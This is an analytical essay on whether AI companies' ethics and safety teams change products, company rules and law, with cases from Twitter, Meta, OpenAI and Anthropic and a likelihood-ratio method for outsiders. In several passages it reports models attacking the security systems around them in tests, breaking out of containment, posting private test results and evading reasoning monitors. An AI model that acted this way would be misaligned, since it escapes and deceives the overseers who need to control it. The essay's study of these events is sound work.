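Some managers saw no need to consult their company's fairness team. A director at a large company said he had never had to, because the company was well managed and fairness issues rarely came up. Academics had criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

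Performance targets and frequent reorganisations made persuasion harder. James, an intern at a company that made its money from users' attention, had to look for proof that the company would lose more by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down. He never saw such concrete evidence. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising, and each time that happens, an ethics worker can lose the colleagues she has spent months winning over.

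Ali and colleagues see this as decoupling, since the companies' daily practice no longer matched their policies. But they think "ethics washing" is too simple a description. Ethics workers got some changes made when they found an ally, though the same problem might go unfixed on another team whose manager wasn't interested.

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) examined whether formal procedures make the results less dependent on luck, using interviews with 26 AI ethics professionals at eight companies between February and July 2023. Some companies required reviews before release and had standard documents for each model. Some had built fairness measures into the software engineers used to test product changes, so engineers saw these measures next to the business figures.

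These arrangements helped staff find and measure problems much more than they helped get them fixed. A product team gives up little when a problem is measured, but fixing it may delay the launch or remove a feature that customers would pay for. At a company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures, one scientist joined a major launch three months before the release date and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best."

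The same scientist described a compromise over a generative AI product. The ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive requests and answers. The product team refused to limit the feature that mattered most to it, which it was excited to sell, but accepted the ethics team's more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system.

Ahlawat and colleagues found that three arguments worked best with product teams: the law requires a change, the change will improve the product, or the company is in a public crisis. According to one participant, a single lawyer who calls something a legal requirement can override any number of unhappy executives. A product manager who worked on fairness said that when there was no legal risk and the work conflicted strongly with the product's goals, there was "virtually no way" to get it done.

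This is roughly what one would expect of a company that wants only profitable results. The staff do change products, so their departments don't look like a pure sham. But a sincere company should sometimes accept an expensive fix that no law requires, and the participants rarely described such a case.

Many interviewees admitted that they knew little about how product teams reached their final decisions. Some thought product managers should have the final say. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how ethics staff try to influence products than of how much they succeed.

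### What 161 studies add

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people who build AI at companies. Responsible AI work has become more professional. In the earlier studies, companies tested for bias mainly after a public embarrassment or because a keen employee insisted. Since 2023, more companies have had standard tests and specialised jobs, and a few count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

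Support from management hasn't kept up. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Staff describe understaffed teams and deadlines that leave time for only a superficial check. The problem is worse at start-ups, because many are focused on staying in business.

A study counts toward the 120 if it mentions the problem at all, and many of the studies drew on interviews with similar people in similar jobs, so the figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of companies neglect the work. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, which has a large responsible-AI programme. This could have made them more lenient, though their main criticism of the industry reflects badly on employers like theirs.

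The larger weakness is in the studies' methods. Interviews were by far the most common, used in 106 studies, while only two studies ran controlled experiments. Researchers therefore know very little about how products would have differed without ethics staff, though they know a lot about how those staff feel.

To find out whether ethics reviews change its products, a large company could choose at random which products get a review at the design stage and which get one just before launch, then compare the number of serious faults a year later. Every product would still be reviewed. Microsoft carries out enough reviews in a year to make this comparison worthwhile. A company that wanted results would presumably want to know which kind of review works.

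The findings also depend on who agreed to be interviewed. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Disappointed employees may be more eager to talk, which would make companies look worse than they are. But the people under the tightest restrictions may have stayed silent, which would make companies look better than they are.

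Most of the 161 studies are about older kinds of machine learning, and Deng and colleagues call for more research at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. A fairness adviser at a social media company in 2021 may have had much less power than someone who tests for catastrophic risks does today. Tracing particular findings from the researchers to the product helps show how much influence the research has.

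### Twitter's photo cropping

From 2018, Twitter cropped the photos in people's timelines with a program trained on data about where people look in a picture. The program centred the crop on the point it rated most eye-catching. In September 2020, users began posting examples in which it had kept a white face and cut out a Black one.

Twitter replied in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (1 October 2020) that it had tested the program before launch and found no racial or gender bias. It had run 200 trials for each pair of groups it compared, too few to detect a modest bias, since chance alone can easily move the result by up to seven percentage points either way.

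The company's researchers then did a larger study, *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021). They placed photos of two celebrities from different groups side by side and recorded which one the program chose. They repeated this 10,000 times for each pair of groups, which reduced the margin of error to about one percentage point. An unbiased program would choose each group half the time.

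| Comparison | How often the program chose the first group |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 58% |
| White and Black people | 54% |
| White and Black women | 57% |
| White and Black men | 52% |

The cause was less clear. When the researchers had the program score each photo separately, its preference for white men over Black men reversed. They suspected that lighter skin stood out more against the dark backgrounds in most of the photos, but they didn't accept this as an excuse. They also checked a complaint that the program focused on women's bodies. It missed the head in about three of every 100 photos for both men and women, usually because of something like the number on a sports shirt.

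Yee and colleagues recommended removing this kind of cropping altogether. They argued that correcting the percentages wouldn't be enough because people would still have no say in how Twitter presented them. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) announced on 19 May that the company agreed. Twitter had begun testing uncropped photos in its phone apps in March and had since extended the change to everyone.

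Twitter probably decided to change the cropping because of users' complaints rather than its researchers' advice. It had promised on 1 October to rely less on automatic cropping and give people more control, before the researchers collected their photos in November. The company might well have made the change without the study.

The study may still have affected how far the change went. Once Twitter's own staff had confirmed the bias, it would have been harder for the company to keep the program and adjust it, or to quietly abandon its promise after the criticism faded. *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms* tested similar programs from Google and Apple, so a useful comparison would be whether those companies also dropped their programs and what pressure they faced at the time.

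Two of the study's three authors belonged to Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team. Twitter laid off the entire team in November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company, VentureBeat reported. A week earlier, the team's leader, Rumman Chowdhury, had said that the team had paused its work because of the takeover and had clear instructions "not to rock the boat", according to ForkLog.

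The layoffs were expected to affect around half of Twitter's staff, so they weren't aimed only at ethics. But a new owner who thought the team was important could have kept a few of its members. By then, Twitter had been showing phone users uncropped photos for about 18 months. That change no longer depended on the people who had argued for it, but the team's unfinished work, including new research on political bias, still did.

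### Meta's research on teenagers

Twitter published its researchers' findings, but Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, didn't volunteer some of its most troubling ones. For at least three years, Meta's staff studied how Instagram affected young people, using focus groups, diaries and surveys of tens of thousands of users. The public learned the details in September 2021, after a former employee, Frances Haugen, gave internal documents to the Wall Street Journal.

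Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence* describes a 2019 presentation on Meta's message board that included the line "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." It also reports a survey of more than 50,000 people in ten countries, in which 48% of teenage girls said they often or always compared their appearance with other people's on Instagram. The researchers thought the Explore page, where an algorithm chooses the posts, was particularly harmful.

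Surveys like these record what teenagers believe about Instagram, but can't establish that it caused their problems. A March 2020 presentation was also worded more carefully than the famous line, reporting that 32% of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies.

In May 2021 the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, said that research suggested the app's effects on teenagers' mental health were "quite small". He may have meant the average effect, which can be small even if a minority suffer badly, and parents would probably have wanted to hear about that minority.

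Meta can't have meant this research as a signal to outsiders, because it kept the studies to itself. It evidently wanted to know the answers, at least when it commissioned the work. But a company can want answers without being willing to act on them, and other people at Meta had different goals. An internal document that came out in court contained the sentence "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens."

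Meta did make some changes. The Los Angeles Times' *How the landmark verdict against Meta and YouTube could hit their businesses* (2026) mentions new parental controls and a version of Instagram for young people, and Meta says it has been building safety tools for more than a decade. Critics, including some child advocacy groups and lawmakers, call such changes inadequate. One can't say how many of the changes came from the work of Meta's researchers without knowing what they recommended and who turned it down.

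The longest list of changes came from the courts. In August 2026 Meta agreed to settle claims by 47 states for $17 billion, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. It also agreed to set a hard cap on children's daily time on Instagram and Facebook, stop push notifications during school hours, improve age checks, strengthen parental controls and limit features that encourage comparison, such as like counts.

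The list roughly shows what Meta hadn't done, or hadn't done thoroughly, seven years after the 2019 presentation. Its researchers had measured how much girls compared themselves with others on Instagram, yet the company was still negotiating with state lawyers over features that encourage such comparison. The settlement doesn't show whether the researchers had asked for these remedies. The settlement money equals about one month of Meta's 2025 revenue.

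Juries had already ruled against Meta twice that year. In March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who said her childhood use of social media had turned into an addiction. The jury held Meta 70% responsible. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta over harm to children's mental health and safety. Meta has appealed the Los Angeles verdict and said it would appeal the New Mexico one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The company argues that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app".

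At the end of October, Meta settled with two more teenagers around the start of another trial, and thousands of lawsuits against social media companies were still pending. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) puts Meta's settlements with nearly all the states and territories at up to $18 billion. The companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people. (A $25 billion penalty that a New Mexico judge ordered in October is a separate matter, about privacy and hate speech.)

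Meta would probably not have accepted the settlement's terms without the lawsuits, but the research contributed a great deal to those lawsuits. The states' investigation followed the newspaper reports about Haugen's documents, and the Los Angeles jury relied heavily on internal studies and messages, according to Hindustan Times. Meta's researchers therefore probably helped change Instagram, though only after a leak and years of litigation. Other companies' lawyers may conclude that it is safer not to do such research, or not to record it.

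### The delay to OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI's Astra is a better test of a release gate, because the company had written the rule in advance. Its Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards for a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, both during development and before release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that it couldn't rule out that level for Astra, and that it would slow the model's development until the safeguards were ready. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* said this could be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risks.

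OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, confirmed the Critical rating. The company had concluded that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks. It restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller ones.

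OpenAI used the time to test and strengthen its protections. New training methods made Astra better at refusing forbidden requests for help with hacking, even when people tried to trick it. In the company's tests, it refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities and added monitors that can stop the model if it seems to be doing something unauthorised.

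Another test was based on the July break-in at Hugging Face. Researchers gave each model very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI released the model on 3 September.

The gate clearly had some effect, but it's hard to say how much it delayed the launch because OpenAI hadn't published a release date. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first announcement. If it had planned to launch in mid-August, it lost about three weeks, but if it had planned on early September, it may have lost very little time. A White House official said OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay the release, which makes it less likely that OpenAI only claimed to delay it.

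OpenAI had reasons to be careful apart from its framework. The break-in at Hugging Face had happened only weeks earlier, and OpenAI had already paused some of Astra's training because of it. The American government was also working out how to evaluate new models before release, and had briefed companies on its plans that same week. Launching a powerful hacking tool then would have risked trouble with customers and officials.

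Anthropic is a partial comparison. In June, before the break-in, it released a safer version of its most cyber-capable model, Mythos, and an executive called the company "deliberately more conservative" about that release. So a company can restrict such a model without a recent accident. But in February Anthropic had withdrawn an earlier promise to pause training if a model's abilities outran the company's control over them. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on. OpenAI could have made the same argument in August to justify continuing.

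The framework probably affected OpenAI's decisions, although the break-in makes it impossible to say by how much. The company's testers also deserve some credit, because someone had to judge whether the model had reached the threshold. They did this even though OpenAI had just disbanded or rearranged their team, depending on whose account one accepts. Without earlier research on refusals and monitoring, OpenAI would have had to wait longer or release Astra with weaker protection. Good safety research can shorten a delay, which is one reason a company in a hurry might fund it.

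OpenAI launched Astra even though its written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. *Safety overview* (2026), which OpenAI published with the model, acknowledged that Astra was less likely to write down incriminating information and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers told it to try. OpenAI pointed out that these were artificial tests, and that in ordinary tests Astra broke safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. It said that keeping reasoning readable remained a core goal of its research.

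Korbak, Balesni and Wang, the safety researchers whom OpenAI fired a month later, had been pressing for exactly that. The company published the finding, which an uncommitted company might have left out, and promised to keep investigating. But the cyber rating came with a written requirement to strengthen safeguards before release, and OpenAI mentioned no such requirement for readable reasoning.

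## Whether the research changes company rules and public policy

A safety team that persuades its company to delay a launch has changed one product. If the team persuades the company to adopt a rule, that rule may affect every later launch, and if it becomes law, the company's rivals have to follow it too. Research can therefore change both the rules a company sets for itself and the laws it supports or opposes.

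A rule is better evidence than a single decision because the company writes it before knowing which product it will delay, or how much it will want to release that product. OpenAI did this with the threshold that later delayed Astra. But a company can rewrite its own rule, and is most tempted to when the rule is about to block something it wants to do.

In its log of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. The next version of the policy allowed six months. Anthropic said it made the change because the shorter interval led to rushed, poorer tests, which may well be true. Still, someone who checked only whether the company was following its policy would have seen compliance improve, even though the company had extended the deadline.

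### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of this policy, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined safety levels for AI, loosely modelled on the American government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials, with stricter precautions at each level. Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build more capable models but could not yet take the precautions required at their level. A footnote added that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the promise to pause as perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

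The promise had an exception for extreme emergencies. In October 2024, Anthropic widened it to allow lower safeguards if another developer was about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund call this an "escape clause" that made all the commitments conditional in principle. Few readers seem to have noticed, and the opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

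In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 became the first model to trigger Level 3, because Anthropic's testers thought it might help a novice make a biological weapon. That month the company also narrowed the Level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that Anthropic hadn't fully kept a 2023 promise to define Level 4, including the tests that would warn of it, before training a Level 3 model. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and referred to the 2024 revision.

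But the rule did change the product. Anthropic built filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and says it did so to comply with Level 3. It might have built them eventually without the policy, as some other companies did. But the policy made the filters a condition of launching, which gave the people working on them a strong claim on other teams' time.

### The February 2026 revision

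On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Subject | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| A model too dangerous for existing safeguards | Pause or delay, unless the escape clause applies | Delay only in limited situations |
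| Help with chemical and biological weapons | Level 3 safeguards | At least the same safeguards |
| Theft of a model by a hostile state | Stronger security at a higher level | A recommendation to the industry |
| AI that does AI research | A written case for safety once a model could replace a junior researcher | A recommendation to the industry, once a model could double the pace of AI progress |
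| Public account of risks | Mainly system cards | Also a risk report every three to six months |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has a clear lead in building a model that could dramatically speed up research, but can't make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic can't. It has made no promise to delay in a close race against careless companies, when a pause would set it back most.

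Anthropic's main reason is that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*. This is close to the excuse that the 2023 footnote ruled out, although Anthropic doesn't claim that rivals' dangerous models make its own acceptable.

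Anthropic (2026) gives other reasons in the announcement: the American government had shown little interest in safety rules, one company could not carry out some of the strongest security measures alone, and tests of dangerous abilities were much harder to interpret than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results.

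The company's research did influence the revision, though in this case it supported loosening a rule. The old policy assumed researchers could tell when a model had crossed a threshold, and they found that they often couldn't.

A cynic could point to the timing of Anthropic's change to its safety thresholds. On 10 February, the company said that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, couldn't yet replace a junior researcher, but that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective. Two weeks later it dropped the junior-researcher threshold and kept only the higher one. In its defence, Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February.

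Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first. They thought a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously. They also thought companies that had copied its policy might now weaken theirs. They later viewed the revision more favourably, partly because they had never expected the company to pause. If it was going to use the escape clause anyway, they preferred that it say so openly and publish more about the risks. But they point out that Anthropic still mostly sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

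I would put more weight on the loss than they do.

A promise that a company will probably break still gives its staff and the press something to hold it to. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member described the old approach as "tying [ourselves] to the mast", which means committing in advance because you expect to want to back out later.

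Some reports linked the revision to the Pentagon's demand that same week that Anthropic drop its limits on military use. But Anthropic refused and lost its Pentagon contracts before the end of the month. The promise it gave up in the revision might have been very expensive to keep later.

### A pause without a rule

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company was also delaying the training of its latest model.

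Staff opinion may have contributed. Six days earlier, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some feared that executives would choose profit. Anthropic had told Mills that it might hold back "even when it costs us".

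*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so the immediate cost of the pause is less obvious than one might expect. The pause is still far more substantial than a promise, but it lacks the condition for resuming that the 2023 policy would have supplied.

### OpenAI's November rules

OpenAI tightened its rules in 2026. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had required adequate safeguards before release for models with High capability in a dangerous field, but required them during development only for models at the next level, Critical. High-capability models therefore didn't need these safeguards while only OpenAI's staff could use them.

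The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were in testing. The same week, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and posted them on a public website. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* described misbehaviour by internal models as one of the biggest fears of many people who work with AI, so the danger was already known.

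In November OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases, which are documented arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for its next use. It also described its two-stage release process, in which it reviews a model before staff use it and again before public release. OpenAI also requires stronger evidence during training that a model behaves as intended. It says these requirements slow its releases, and that it held back GPT‑6.1 Astra to meet them. OpenAI was less specific about who checks the decisions, which "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group.

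Incidents explain much of the timing of the changes. OpenAI dates them from the break-in at Hugging Face, which it says showed that isolating a model from outside systems isn't enough. Then, on 20 September, a model in training exploited a network fault to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company says its new measures were not solely a response to the break-in, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Astra's cybersecurity rating had also given it reason to act.

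The remedies, however, were older than the incidents. Anthropic had drawn on methods for writing safety cases in its October 2024 policy. In 2025, safety researchers at several companies had argued for monitoring models by reading their reasoning, which OpenAI now does widely. The break-in gave executives a reason to adopt these ideas. A safety department may therefore look useless for a year before its ideas become company rules. But if executives act on those ideas only after an accident, the department can't do much to prevent the first one.

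### From company rules to a federal bill

Company rules can also become models for law. Eleven other companies adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund say these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A company can't rewrite a law by itself, so their influence on law may be the most durable effect of the original policy.

In 2025 Anthropic lobbied against a federal bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI, and its lobbying annoyed White House officials, according to *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). That September it backed SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*.

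In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. The bill would require companies to test their most powerful models, publish the findings and admit independent evaluators. But it would also override state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, including most of SB 53.

Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) notes that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to order the block. Wiblin explains that the department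 would have to show that nothing less restrictive would work, and prove its case again when the order expired after 45 days.

Opinions differed on Anthropic's draft AI bill. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading laboratories had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws, thought it would leave people less protected than they already were. Both comments appear in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, by contrast, complained that the bill could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026).

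Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the damage threshold came from California law. He said the company would rewrite the section on state laws and look again at the threshold. He also mentioned two additions prompted by the summer's incidents. Courts could halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model, and companies would have to report a model that broke out of containment and reached outside systems. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi), which includes his reply, rejects most of it but calls the power over internal use a big improvement.

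### Whether the bill fits the research

The reporting rule fits Anthropic's discovery that its own models had breached real systems during tests. The power to block a model fits the company's research much less well, because its researchers had concluded that tests often can't show whether a model is dangerous. In such cases Anthropic added safeguards as a precaution, but a government with the same ambiguous results would probably lose in court, because the draft would require it to prove an imminent danger.

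The draft also fits poorly with Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause, which was that one company can't safely stop alone. The obvious remedy for that is a law that can stop all of them. Williams and Freund had argued in the spring that Anthropic's own logic required it to push harder for regulation, but Anthropic proposed a law under which it would be difficult to stop any company.

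Distrust of the government may explain this. The Trump administration had banned Anthropic from Pentagon contracts and, in June, forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Bullock said that someone who takes safety seriously might still want weaker emergency powers if they expect a president to abuse them.

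Wiblin accepts that worry but suggests letting state attorneys general go to the same court, or leaving the power to halt models with the states. Fear of the White House is a good reason to limit its power, but it is a poor reason to limit California's. The draft included neither option, and it listed the states' power to halt a model among the things they might lose, although a drafting error left that clause unconnected to the rest.

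### What the employees asked for

Researchers can also try to influence the law directly. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They wanted the option of slowing down later and didn't ask for an immediate pause. They wrote that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

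Some company leaders signed the letter alongside their employees, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026).

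In September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules and backed four California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors and another on biological threats. These measures would help governments learn what companies are doing, which any system for pacing AI would need, but they wouldn't slow any company down. Anthropic's October draft didn't include a mechanism for pacing either. Cimino said the ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into law, and that it would explore them in the coming months. That is a fair reason to leave out a limit on the pace of development, but a bill could still have funded research on how to enforce one.

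Employees may have had more effect on political spending. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, abandoned plans to spend a further $25 million. *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (International Business Times, 2026), relaying Axios, presents this as an example of researchers' growing influence. Companies had offered some of these researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. If the account is right, the researchers changed company policy because they were hard to replace, regardless of what their papers had found.

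### What lobbying can show

A company can take its safety research seriously and still lobby against a safety law, just as a carmaker can take its crash tests seriously and still oppose a lower speed limit. For example, a company whose researchers find that AI could help someone make a weapon may oppose a law on dangerous models because it thinks the law would do nothing about weapons or would give power to the wrong official.

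The company may also use the finding to fix its own model while resisting outside control. Its research department would then be producing results, even if the company had little commitment to safety beyond its own interests. Lobbying is therefore better evidence about commitment than about whether anyone uses the research.

Support for a law needs the same caution, because a large company gains from rules that it already meets and its smaller rivals don't. Anthropic already publishes a safety framework and risk reports, so parts of its bill would add little burden. Independent evaluators and court orders against internal use would be a greater burden, which counts in Anthropic's favour.

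When a company opposes one remedy for a danger, the more revealing question is whether it offers another. Anthropic did offer a bill, but it was too weak given the uncertainty that the company's own researchers had described. The people who wrote the bill may not have consulted those researchers. Wiblin complains that Anthropic promoted it so privately that insiders had little chance to object, and researchers who hadn't seen the bill couldn't have corrected it. By late October the company had promised a new draft but not produced one. The main thing to check in that draft is whether its clause on blocking a model would let a government act on the kind of ambiguous test result that leads Anthropic to add its own safeguards.

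## How an outsider can weigh the evidence

In 2026, OpenAI delayed its Astra model, then fired three safety researchers a month after releasing it. The delay suggests that the company wanted its researchers' findings, but the firings suggest that it didn't want to hear from some of those researchers. It isn't obvious which should count for more.

An outsider can use likelihood ratios to compare the two explanations. For each observation, the outsider estimates how probable it would be at a company that mainly wants results and at one that mainly wants to look responsible, then divides the first number by the second. An observation with a ratio of 1 shouldn't change anyone's mind, however impressive it sounds. A ratio of 4 is fairly strong evidence that the company mainly wants results, and a ratio of 0.5 is mild evidence that it mainly wants to look responsible.

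To combine several observations, start with the odds you would have given before seeing any of them, and multiply by each ratio in turn.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Someone with no opinion about a company starts at even odds (1 to 1) and then learns five things about it.

| Observation | Chance if the company wants results | Chance if it wants to look responsible | Ratio | Odds so far |
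|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has a research department | 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| The department publishes often | 60% | 60% | 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| It published a damaging finding before a release | 30% | 10% | 3 | 3.3 to 1 |
| The company delayed a release at real cost | 20% | 5% | 4 | 13.2 to 1 |
| It dismissed a dissenting researcher for disputed reasons | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 6.6 to 1 |

Odds of 6.6 to 1 correspond to a probability of 6.6 ÷ 7.6, or about 87%, that the company mainly wants results. This doesn't mean that 87% of the department's work is sincere.

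The first two observations, which a company is most likely to mention on its website, hardly change the odds. Almost all the change comes from the finding and the delay. The dismissal halves the odds, but this doesn't cancel the effect of the delay.

The starting odds matter too, because two people can update by the same factor and still disagree. With a factor of 6.6, a cynic who began at 1 to 4 would end at 1.65 to 1, or about 62%, and an admirer who began at 4 to 1 would end at about 96%.

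### When the delay was good publicity

The delay has a ratio of 4 because it was expensive, and a company that only wanted to look responsible would seldom pay so much. But suppose newspapers praised the company for its caution and its share price rose, as Anthropic's did when it paused some releases in November. A company that cared only about its image might then be as likely to delay a release as one that cared about safety. If both had a 20% chance of doing so, the ratio would be 1 and the final odds would fall from 6.6:1 to 1.65:1, a probability of about 62%.

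The relevant loss is the one the company expected when it made the decision. A delay that turned out to be popular is still good evidence if the executives expected a disaster, though outsiders rarely know what executives expected.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the observations are independent under either account, so that one doesn't make another more likely. The finding and the delay probably aren't independent. If the finding was that the model could break into banks, customers and governments would have demanded a delay whatever the company wanted. Perhaps 60% of companies that want results would delay after publishing such a finding, compared with 50% of the others. The delay then has a ratio of only 1.2, and the final odds are about 2 to 1, or 66%.

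A connection can also make bad news worse. If the dismissed researcher wrote the damaging finding, the dismissal looks much more like a punishment. Suppose 2% of companies that want results would dismiss the author of such a finding for disputed reasons, compared with 20% of the others. The ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the final odds are 1.32 to 1, or 57%. (Ten newspaper articles about one dismissal are still one observation.)

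Real ratios are guesses, because nobody has a list of companies whose motives are certain, so a figure like 87% is far less exact than it looks. The method is useful for showing where two people disagree. They may agree about the dismissal and differ only on whether the delay was expensive, which they can then try to find out. It also helps to choose a ratio before learning which company an observation is about. Otherwise someone who likes Anthropic may give its delays a 4 and OpenAI's a 1.5.

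### Common indicators

Journalists and campaigners tend to judge these departments by the same few facts. Nobody has measured how well these facts separate the two kinds of company, so the last column of the table is a judgement based on the cases and studies so far.

| Indicator | If the company wants results | If the department is for show | How well it discriminates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Grows with the products that need study | Stays large enough to mention in public | Poorly, because salaries cost both companies the same |
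| Share of compute | Researchers get chips that product teams also want | The company promises chips and delivers few | Fairly well, if outsiders can see what the team received |
| Papers | Some contain bad news about products on sale | Most are about old models or distant risks | Poorly by number, fairly well by subject and timing |
| Reporting line | Leads to someone who can overrule a product team | Leads to someone who gains from a quick launch or good press | Poorly, because most moves have an innocent explanation |
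| Veto used | Now and then, even when nobody outside is pressing | Never, or only after an accident | Well, if the delay was expensive |
| Publication rights | In writing, with narrow exceptions for secrets | Subject to changes of tone by lawyers or publicists | Well, but the contracts are usually private |
| Departures | About as common as elsewhere in the company | Several people leave and describe being ignored | Poorly by number, better if the accounts agree on details |
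| Closures | Someone else inherits the work and its authority | The work stops or loses any say over launches | Poorly on the day, fairly well a year later |

The indicators at the top of the table are easier to observe than the better ones, which may be why people quote them so often. A raw count of departures, for example, can mislead. If a fifth of an AI company's staff leave every year, a safety team of 25 should lose about five people a year even if the company follows its advice. Five resignations would make a striking headline, but the team's departure rate would be about the same as the company's, a ratio of about 1.

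Indicators are also more useful together. A large safety team with no compute is a worse sign than a small team with plenty, because the company is spending on headcount, which outsiders can see, but not on compute.

### What outsiders can't see

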